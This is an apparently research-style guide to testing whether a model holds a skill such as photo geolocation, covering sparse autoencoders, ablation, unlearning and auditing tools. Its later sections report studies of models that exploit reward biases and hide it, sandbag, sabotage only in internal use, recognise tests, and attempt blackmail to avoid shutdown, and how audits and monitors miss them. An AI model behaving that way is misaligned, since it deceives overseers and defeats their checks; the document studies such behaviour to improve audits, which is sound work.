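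An SAE is also likely to discard information that is spread thinly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations with one stable component and another spread over many perpendicular directions. Suppose both components have a typical size of 1 and the second is spread over 100 directions. Its typical strength in each direction is then only 0.1, so latents with a threshold of 0.5 would almost never respond to it. The reconstruction would keep the stable component but lose half of the activation's squared length. The earlier calculation with 54 directions showed that using many weak directions is also the most efficient way to store a precise position when there is noise, so an SAE would be worst at detecting the encoding that information theory favours.

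But a larger error doesn't always mean that more of the model's function is lost. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs after removing a linearly predictable part of the activations. On the language model Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary ones. Yet replacing several layers' activations with these SAEs' reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than using ordinary SAEs' reconstructions did.

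The tester therefore has to measure how much the skill itself suffers when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. One way is to run the model on the reconstructed activations and ask it where photographs were taken. If it still writes fluently and names the right country but can no longer identify the neighbourhood, the SAE has dropped something the skill needs. A probe fitted to the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct can then show whether it contains readable information about position. The test has to use photographs because many public SAEs are trained on text, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data often have larger reconstruction errors.

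### Sparse autoencoders on geographic data

Several research groups have applied SAEs to networks built for geographic data. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with about 20 active latents on three location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into a vector describing the place. The SAEs explained 92 to 99 percent of the variance for SatCLIP, which learned from satellite images, and Climplicit, which learned from climate data. For GeoCLIP, which learned to match coordinates with Flickr photographs, they explained only 52 percent on locations spread evenly over land and 65 percent on places people visit.

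GeoCLIP is the closest of the three to photo geolocation, and its SAE left out the most, possibly because GeoCLIP first converts coordinates into many sine and cosine waves, which could spread information about position thinly across the vector. The SAE was also small, with only as many latents as the vector has numbers, so a larger one might do better. The latents that Betti and colleagues describe come from Climplicit and cover large regions, including rainforest in the Amazon basin, deserts in Australia and archaeological sites in the Middle East. None identifies a neighbourhood. The encoders also receive the coordinates as input, so they never have to work out a location from a picture.

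*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to vectors that each describe a 10-metre square of satellite imagery. In one dataset, 88 percent of the SAE latents matched at most one of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland, and most matched none. The original vector dimensions matched a median of 12. The latents also varied more over short distances. For two SAE designs, 23 to 32 percent of the latents' variance lay within patches 640 metres across, compared with 9 percent for the original dimensions.

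Benson and colleagues also trained an SAE whose dictionary stayed fixed at random directions, and its latents were just as specific and local. Both properties therefore came from allowing few latents to be active, not from anything the SAE had learned about the network. Learning the dictionary improved only reconstruction, leaving one-eighth as much variance unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) cites a similar result for SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. A tester who finds latents that seem to pick out districts of Tokyo should therefore train a second SAE with a frozen random dictionary and check whether its latents pick out the districts equally well.

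## Removing or replacing parts to see what the skill needs

After a search finds a candidate latent or direction, the tester removes it or replaces its value to see whether the model's answers depend on it. The same test works for neurons, subspaces and whole layers, so "part" here means any of these.

### Running the test

The tester starts with photographs that the model locates correctly with web search and written reasoning turned off. The tester records the log odds of the right neighbourhood over a nearby one, because counting right answers alone can hide a large effect. Suppose twenty neurons each add 0.2 to the log odds of "Shibuya" over "Ikebukuro", for a total of 4, so the model gives Shibuya a probability of 98.2 percent. Removing one neuron lowers this to 97.8 percent, and removing ten lowers it to 88.1 percent. Shibuya remains the more likely answer until all twenty are removed.

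The tester removes one part, then groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, adding the parts with the largest estimated effects first. For comparison, the tester also removes several random groups of each size from the same layers. The random parts should be about as active on these photographs as the chosen ones, because removing neurons that were already near zero would change nothing.

The random groups matter because almost any large disturbance changes a model's behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models to try to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. A direction taken from a probe worked no better than random directions. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A tester should therefore measure general ability separately from the skill, and include written answers such as captions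 for the same photographs.

### What to put in place of the part

Suppose a neuron's output averages 5 on street photographs from Tokyo, with 5.5 in Shibuya and 4.5 in Ikebukuro. Setting it to zero on a typical Shibuya photograph changes it by 5.5, although the averages for the two districts differ by only 1. Later layers may only work properly when the value is near 5, so zeroing can break the model even if it doesn't need the neuron's information about neighbourhoods.

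Setting the output to its mean, 5, removes the difference between the districts and keeps the usual level. A mean over photographs of Tokyo removes information about the district, while a mean over photographs from around the world may also remove information about the country. If the encoding is curved, the mean can itself be an unnatural value. For example, the average of the points on the circle of days is its centre, where no day lies.

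Swapping in 4.5 from an Ikebukuro photograph tests a more specific prediction, that the answer will move towards "Ikebukuro". General damage is unlikely to produce that answer. But a swap also brings in whatever else the part encodes about the other photograph. The attempts to move landmarks to Rome, for example, often replaced the landmark too. The two photographs should therefore be as similar as possible in weather, time of day and type of street.

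Zero and the mean are nearly the same for a neuron that is silent on most inputs. For other parts, a tester should try all three replacements. If zeroing the part removes the skill but replacing it with the mean or the swap has little effect, the skill probably depends on the part's usual level and not on its information about the neighbourhood.

### When removing a part changes nothing

Removing a part that the model uses can be harmless because another part already does the same job (redundancy) or because later layers change their behaviour to compensate (self-repair).

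Fact recall, which Shone and Dunlap traced along several paths, is a measured case of redundancy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, deleting the fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more neurons. A tester who removed only one of those neurons at a time could have concluded that the model needed none of them.

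When the researchers disrupted the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it answered Borges instead of García Márquez, because the other clues still pointed to a famous Latin American writer. A geolocation model might similarly answer "Shinjuku" after losing "Shibuya", and a score based on distance would barely change.

The best-known case of self-repair comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying.

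Some compensation happens without any backup parts. Transformers rescale activation vectors to a standard size, so removing one contribution makes the others larger. For example, if three perpendicular contributions have lengths of 2, 1 and 1, their sum has a length of 2.45. Removing the longest reduces that length to 1.41, and rescaling then makes each of the other two 1.73 times as large as before.

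To detect self-repair, the tester can record the outputs of all the later parts, then remove the chosen part while holding those outputs at their recorded values. If the answer changes now but didn't when the later parts could respond, they were compensating for the removal. If the answer still doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the chosen part may normally affect the answer through the later parts that the tester has frozen.

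Redundant parts need to be removed together, but the neurons alone in Qwen3-8B form about 98 billion pairs, too many to test one by one. A practical search removes the most important group of parts, re-estimates the effect of each remaining part, and repeats. The new estimates can reveal backups that had little effect until the first group was removed.

### When the damage only looks specific

The opposite error is to remove a part that many skills share and conclude that it serves only one of them. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5 percent of neurons as "safety neurons". Replacing only their activations restored more than 90 percent of the models' safety performance. But the neurons most important for safety overlapped substantially with those most important for helpfulness, although safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns. Someone who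 silenced these neurons and tested only safety could mistake them for a separate safety mechanism.

In geolocation, it is especially easy to mistake general damage for the loss of a specific skill, because general damage affects precise answers first. If removing a part adds 5 km of error to the model's position estimate, the model will still name the right country almost every time but will usually miss the neighbourhood. The model seems to have lost a skill for identifying neighbourhoods, but any noise of that size would have the same effect.

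Removing random groups of equal size may do less overall damage than removing the chosen group, so the tester should also compare groups that do equal damage. If removing the chosen group raises the model's loss on captions by 3 percent, the tester should enlarge the random groups until removing them also raises it by 3 percent, then compare the effects on geolocation. The tester should also include another skill that requires fine detail, such as identifying bird species. If removing the chosen group harms neighbourhood answers far more than bird identification, and removing a different group does the reverse, general damage is unlikely to explain either result.

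### Locating a fact and changing it

If removing parts of a model shows where it stores a fact, editing the fact there seems a natural next step. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea. Its method for locating facts, causal tracing, restores parts instead of removing them. The researcher records the model's activations on a prompt about the Space Needle, then runs the model again with enough noise added to the tokens of the name that it no longer answers "Seattle". Next, the researcher restores one recorded activation at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

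Some of the strongest effects came from MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. The researchers' editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such MLP so that the model gives a different answer about the name. After one edit, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows which layer to edit. For each fact, they compared the largest tracing effect at each layer with how well an edit worked there. Tracing did not predict the best layer to edit. In the language model GPT-J, ROME's average rewrite score, which measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer, was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every layer except the last.

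An edit can succeed without changing the place that stores the original fact. It only has to add a signal for "Rome" that is stronger than the signal for "Paris" by the time the model answers. So a successful edit shows that the edited layer can influence the answer, but not that it stored the fact.

Researchers later narrowed this conclusion by testing whether the old answer is really gone. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues compared ways of choosing which parts to edit. When they changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the fact, edits to the parts that look up the fact held up better than edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Location can therefore matter a great deal for removing a fact, even if it matters little for overwriting one.

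### Unlearning that hides the answer

Developers can use "unlearning" methods to retrain a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap examined public models after unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

凤凰网 reports that the test has 1,987 questions and that the researchers examined 23 models. On the usual version, where the model picks A, B, C or D, some models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

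Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In several models, the researchers restored only a few dozen neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. The methods hid answers in two main ways.

- Some made cybersecurity text act like the trigger of a backdoor. When the model reads such text, its internal computation goes wrong. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.
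- Four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) blocked the answer near the output, after the model seemed to have worked it out in the middle layers. They made neurons that are active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as active, and in TAR's case hundreds of times.

For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed the single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions. The models then ranked the right answer first on between 72 and 84 percent of the questions, up from between 32 and 47 percent. This direction controls whether the knowledge appears, but doesn't contain it. An auditor who found a direction like this for geolocation could easily mistake a block on the skill for the skill itself.

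The other nine models may still have the knowledge, since a different test might recover it. Other groups have reached similar conclusions about unlearning in general. *Erase or Hide?* found that widely used methods create neurons that suppress the target knowledge without erasing it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed on standard tests to have forgotten information, but not when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

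Retraining gives a stricter test. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on others that could not be inferred from them. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88 percent of its original level, according to 凤凰网. Since the retraining did not supply the answers, the model must have kept much of the information.

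The same design would work for neighbourhoods. After trying to remove the skill, a tester could retrain the model on photographs from half of Tokyo's districts and test it on the rest. Rapid recovery in the other districts would suggest that the knowledge had survived, provided that a model that never had the skill learned much more slowly from the same photographs.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

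All of these tests depend on choosing the right parts to remove. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for parts in a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each piece reads one weighted sum of its input, using the weights v, and writes the result along a fixed direction u. The matrix may need more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

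Training splits the original weights into pieces that add up to them, with as few pieces as possible needed on any one input. A second network estimates each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, for each token. The method then multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with an importance of 1 is therefore always kept in full, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or scaled to any level in between.

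The output has to stay the same under every combination of these removals. This guards against a third kind of misleading null result, in which removing a whole group hides the importance of its members. If one piece adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. Braun and colleagues count both pieces as important. Nobody can try every combination, so they test random ones and also search for those that damage the output most.

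They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them per token. With random removals, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original had reached after about 27 percent of its training. When they kept only the pieces with an importance above 0.5, the loss was 3.02, which the original had reached after 8 percent. So the pieces capture much of the model's behaviour but leave out a good deal of what it learned late in training, when one might expect a rare, precise skill to appear.

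The search for harmful combinations exposed a larger weakness. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore still severely damage the model's predictions, although Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable. The researchers wrote in their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the importance of these harsher tests casts some doubt on subnetworks from other methods.

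The method has two advantages for studying a skill that no single neuron carries. First, many of the pieces in the attention layers seem to span several heads, so they could capture a mechanism that removing one head at a time would miss. Second, the number of pieces in use stayed about the same when the researchers increased the method's capacity up to fourfold, whereas sparse autoencoders tend to split features more finely as they get larger.

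Decomposing a large model this way would take a lot of computing power. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation by separating out only the pieces that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. A tester could choose street photographs as those inputs, but the published tests cover toy models and small language models.

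### Training a skill into a removable part

Developers can decide before training where in a model a skill will go, instead of searching for it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a way to do this. A network learns by adjusting its weights after each batch of training data, and gradient routing controls which weights a given kind of data can adjust.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed an improved version called SGTM. They reserve some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the subject they want to remove. The whole network makes predictions on text about that subject, but only the reserved parts learn from it. They switch the reserved parts off for some of the other text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They train normally on unlabelled text. After training, they set the reserved weights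 to zero.

The method is useful even when some of the training text is unlabelled. In a test that removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved parts once those parts had begun to handle Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the researchers increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

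Shilov and colleagues also tested whether removing the reserved parts had erased the model's ability to predict Spanish or only made it less likely to output Spanish. The removal could make Spanish words very improbable even if the model could still predict which one came next, so they adjusted the output scores afterward and measured the loss again. Similarly, a tester who removes a part and finds that the model no longer names neighbourhoods should check how it ranks them against each other.

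They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Reserving the parts made training on general knowledge 6 percent slower. To measure how easily the knowledge returned, they retrained the model on biology text until it did as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment also needed 92 million, so by this measure removing the reserved parts was as thorough as never training on the subject.

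In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate group of neurons for each subject to every layer. They used four groups, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each group can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a group worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deletion did not reduce general performance, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining as after filtering. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes a related approach with mixture-of-experts models, moving hazardous knowledge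 into experts that developers can remove.

The GRAM researchers measured only how well the models predict text, and Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Geolocation could well be one of them, since it draws on reading, architecture and plants. These methods also can't show where an ordinary model keeps a skill, because they create the location. They could still help check a search method. If a team trained a model to keep its geolocation skill in a known group of neurons, and a removal test failed to find that group, the test would deserve little trust on other models.

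### Reading the results

The patterns in the table assume that the tester has compared each removal with random groups and measured general ability separately.

| One part removed | Group removed | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost, general ability intact | Skill lost | The skill needs that part | Swap in a value from another place and see if the answer follows |
| No change | Skill lost | Redundancy, or self-repair after the single removal | Hold later parts at their recorded outputs |
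| Small loss | Loss grows steadily with the group | The skill is distributed over the group | Find how many parts restore it |
| Skill lost | No change | Parts of the group cancel each other out | Remove them in other combinations |
| No change | No change | The group isn't needed, or the model has another route | Estimate effects again and enlarge the group |
| Skill and general ability lost | Both lost | Damage to a shared part | Compare with random groups that do equal damage |
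| Skill lost, but a new question format or brief retraining restores it | Same | The removal hid the skill | Look for what blocks the answer |

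## Planning an audit and judging one that found nothing

A removal test requires a neuron, direction or latent to remove, and in many audits the search finds none for the skill. The auditor then has to decide what to report. How strongly this null result suggests that the skill is absent depends on how often the same search would find the skill in a model that has it.

### Where an audit relies on localization

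Auditors increasingly use AI agents to do the searching. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes one such agent. It receives a transcript and a list of claims about what the model represented while producing it, for example that the model recognised the situation as a test. The agent picks a token, and a tool returns a readout of the activation vector at that token. After several readouts, the agent decides whether each claim holds and quotes its evidence. Human auditors follow much the same steps, nearly all of which work best for a localized skill.

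The auditor first chooses which layers and tokens to read. In this set-up, every readout came from layer 71. An auditor who reads only one layer and a few tokens may miss a location that the model represents across many image patches or written tokens.

Next, a tool turns the vector into something readable. Linear probes and SAE latents read it along fixed directions, so the concept needs its own direction. The auditor then looks for a label that matches the skill. This fails if an SAE has split a curve among several latents whose labels look unrelated. The agent's instructions partly address this by having it look for families of related words and trust an idea more when it recurs at nearby tokens.

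The auditor can then steer with the best candidate or remove it. A lack of effect is informative only if no other part of the network can do the same job. It may also mean that the auditor built the wrong candidate. In the backdoor experiments by Harabor and colleagues, a direction built from the trigger worked better than one built from general questions, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

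The write-up can also overstate what an audit failed to find. In one transcript from the Anthropic test, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The agent had to judge whether the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". Its tool listed no Russian words at the earlier tokens, so it answered that "there are no Russian-specific representations" there. A different tool had found some. The agent should have reported only that its own tool listed none.

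### How internal tools do on planted behaviours

To measure how well audits work, researchers train models to misbehave in known ways and ask auditors to work out what was planted. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught a model that the systems scoring its answers in training had certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it did so. Four teams investigated it without knowing any of this, and three identified the hidden objective. The successful methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well internal tools would have worked alone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model and its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so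 other auditors can try their own tools on it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. It contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, that they don't disclose when asked. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the agent's results, so a tool's accuracy when tested alone can overstate how much it helps an audit.

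Other tools describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data. Such a tool might read a distributed code, because the describing model receives the whole vector. But it is also a powerful decoder, so it might infer a location from information that the original model never combined.

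Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this to three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely;
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output.

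The neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours. In a separate test, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without any training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The comparison requires a version of the model from before it learned the behaviour. An auditor studying geolocation is unlikely to have one, because models probably pick up this skill gradually from enormous numbers of images and captions.

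### What the J-lens finds and leaves out

The readouts in Anthropic's test came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which provides one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Suppose someone slightly changes the activation vector h at token t in layer ℓ. This changes the final layer's vector at that token and at later ones. The J-lens averages the effect over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts:

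J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

The model's output step then converts J_ℓh into a score for every token, and the auditor reads the highest-scoring words. On average, the activation would make the model more likely to write these words, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer.

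The researchers applied both the J-lens and the logit lens to the model that favoured chocolate. They gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23, and checked each lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer. With the J-lens, "reward" and "bias" appeared regularly, even on prompts unrelated to the hidden objective. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, or in a baseline model trained without the objective.

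A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the J-lens ranked words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" highly, but it surfaced almost none of them in the baseline model. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens found no signal in either model, so an auditor who tested only those requests would have missed the problem.

These are good results for a method that needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. But the researchers knew what they had planted, so they knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list made up mostly of words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

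The agent test is closer to a real audit. It covered 18 claims about six transcripts, and a judge scored each answer out of 10. The agent did modestly better with the J-lens than with SAE latents on four claims and worse on one. With the J-lens, it roughly matched an agent that used natural language autoencoders on four of the six transcripts but did much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. Natural language autoencoders had an advantage because the correct answers came from the study that introduced them.

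The J-lens misses several things that matter for geolocation. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Many neighbourhood names take several tokens, and a latitude has no word. The researchers have derived directions for some longer phrases but suspect that the method can be improved. The lens produces an unstructured list, so "Japan", "Portugal" and "tram" wouldn't show whether the model linked the tram to Japan or Portugal. Little of its output is readable in the first third of the layers. Even in the layers where it works, the words it finds account for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

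Some skills may bypass J-lens directions. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a wide band of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that require two reasoning steps without writing them out. Its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. The researchers think that well-practised, automatic processing doesn't depend on these directions. Recognising a street at a glance could be an example, although they didn't test it. They don't claim that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring a model.

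### One latent against one probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical safety task, recognising prompts written with harmful intent. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, including jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) absent from the training data. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

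A linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe that combined about 20 latents fit them but did noticeably worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on held-out prompts of the familiar kind, and 0.048 lower on the new kind. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for the new prompts, so an auditor should check reconstructions on inputs unlike the ones used to develop the tools.

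In this case, an auditor who searched for a single "harmful intent" latent would have missed something that a probe can detect almost perfectly using one direction. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, and auditors can only label examples of something they already suspect. A good probe may also combine many separate concepts, so its success doesn't show that the model has a single concept of harmful intent.

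The latents were useful for finding mistakes in the data. One that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected this, which probably helped the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached similar conclusions on a wider range of tasks. Adding SAE probes to simpler ones did not consistently improve results, and simpler methods could also find faults in datasets.

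The two largest company interpretability teams have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its team's shift from complete reverse-engineering to specific safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

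### Which tests miss which encodings

In the table below, a miss means the test finds nothing although the model has the skill. A false alarm means the test points to something the model doesn't use, or suggests a skill the model lacks. The J-lens column covers the middle layers, because near the output the lens will show the word any model is about to write.

| How the model encodes places | Neuron search | Coordinate probe | SAE label search | J-lens | Removing one neuron |
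|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per place | Found | False alarm | Found if the place is common | Found if the name is one token | Found |
| Latitude and longitude directions | Miss | Found | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| One direction per place | Miss | False alarm | Found if the place is common | Found if the name is one token | Miss |
| Curve or surface | Miss | Miss, or false alarm for a straight direction | Miss | Miss | Miss |
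| Combination code, such as 3-5-7 | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Many small rules | Miss | False alarm | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Clues only, without the skill | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm if the removal does general damage |

The table's entries follow from how each encoding and test works. Nobody has run all five tests on one model with a known encoding, and a real model could mix several forms. Even so, the table shows that the tests share blind spots. For example, all five miss a combination code. Five null results may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

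The coordinate probe gives the most false alarms, because it can compute a longitude from place directions or from clues that the model never combines. Any of the five tests can raise a false alarm on a model without the skill (last row), which is a reason to include such models in any trial of an audit.

### Dispositions and skills

Most of the planted behaviours in these exercises are dispositions, things a model tends to do, such as flattering users, whereas geolocation is a skill, something a model can do when asked. A disposition may leave a trace on almost any input, as "reward" did when the model was doing arithmetic. Whatever a model uses to recognise Shibuya probably stays inactive until the model is shown a street. A tool that reliably finds hidden loyalties could therefore be poor at finding skills.

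Skills are easier to test from the outside, because the model's answers can be checked. One such skill is working out where in Tokyo a photograph was taken. The city's 23 central wards cover about 630 square kilometres, so a random guess within them lands within 1 km of the right spot about 0.5 percent of the time. If a model places 20 of 100 unpublished photographs that precisely, it has the skill, however the skill is encoded. An auditor who only needs to know whether the skill exists doesn't need to test further.

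For dispositions, good behaviour in a test proves less, because a model may behave well only when it recognises the test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. The model never did so in 180 runs, but in 71 percent of them it stated that the situation was a test. Removing 28 J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation" revealed a disposition that the ordinary test had missed. The model then called the situation a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

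An audit can also miss a disposition by testing the model in the wrong setting. For another auditing exercise, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work. The models did so during internal use but generally not elsewhere, so an auditor who gave them typical public prompts would have missed both the sabotage and the activations that accompany it.

A model can also have a skill that doesn't show in its behaviour. The model may refuse to answer, an unlearning method may have blocked the answer, or the model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models for a detection exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and some of the models underperformed only under certain conditions. Ordinary questioning can't rule out a skill in such cases, so an audit also has to try to bring it out.

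### An audit that does not need a localized skill

The audit should start with behaviour. The auditor collects several hundred unpublished photographs and asks the model for its best guess of where each was taken, using many different wordings. Some prompts should include worked examples, and some should allow written reasoning while others forbid it. The auditor picks the prompt that scores best on half of the photographs and reports its score on the other half. If the model places none of 300 photographs within 1 km of the correct location, its true success rate on photographs like these is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

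If the score is low, the auditor fine-tunes the model on labelled photographs from half of Tokyo's districts and tests it on photographs from the rest. This is the retraining test for a removed skill, applied to an unaltered model. The fine-tuning also teaches the model to answer in the right form and overrides any tendency to refuse.

A comparison model that lacks the skill should get the same training, because general methods such as reading address plates would help in every district. The auditor tests both models after 10, 100 and 1,000 photographs. A large jump in the audited model alone after 10 photographs would be strong evidence of a hidden skill. If both models improve slowly and at the same rate, they are probably learning something new.

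The auditor looks inside the model only after this, starting with large parts and working down. The auditor first runs the model on two similar photographs, one from Shibuya and one from Ikebukuro, and replaces the activation vectors at every token in a whole layer of one run with those from the other. If the model can name both districts and the swap changes its answer to the other district, information about the district passes through that layer. The auditor then swaps smaller subspaces, such as 256, 64, 16 and 4 dimensions, and finally single directions, using random subspaces of the same size as controls. Each stage gives a useful result. If swapping 64 dimensions changes the answer to the other district but swapping 16 does not, the auditor can report a bound on where the skill is carried without finding a dedicated feature.

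A linear subspace may not capture the code, as with the onion code, so the auditor should also swap groups of neurons and attention heads. Every prompt in the audit has to ask for the location, because a probe can fail under one prompt and succeed under another.

The auditor also needs positive controls, which are models in which someone has planted a skill in a known form. One way to make them is to give arbitrary code names to 105 real street corners and train a model to produce the right code name for new photographs of each corner. An extra term in the training objective can pull one layer's activation vector towards a pattern the auditor chose for each corner. Some models would have a separate direction for each corner, while others would use patterns from the 3-5-7 code, which has 105 positions.

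The model might learn the names in another way and ignore the planted patterns. To check, whoever made the control swaps the patterns of two corners and confirms that the model's answer changes to match. Someone else should then run the audit without knowing which models contain a planted skill, and should decide beforehand what counts as a finding.

### What a null result is worth

The sensitivity of an audit is the share of models with the skill in which the audit finds it. Suppose the audit finds all 20 of 20 planted skills. The true sensitivity could still be below 100 percent, because an imperfect audit can have a lucky run. With a sensitivity of s, the chance of finding all 20 is s²⁰. This is 5 percent when

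s = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86,

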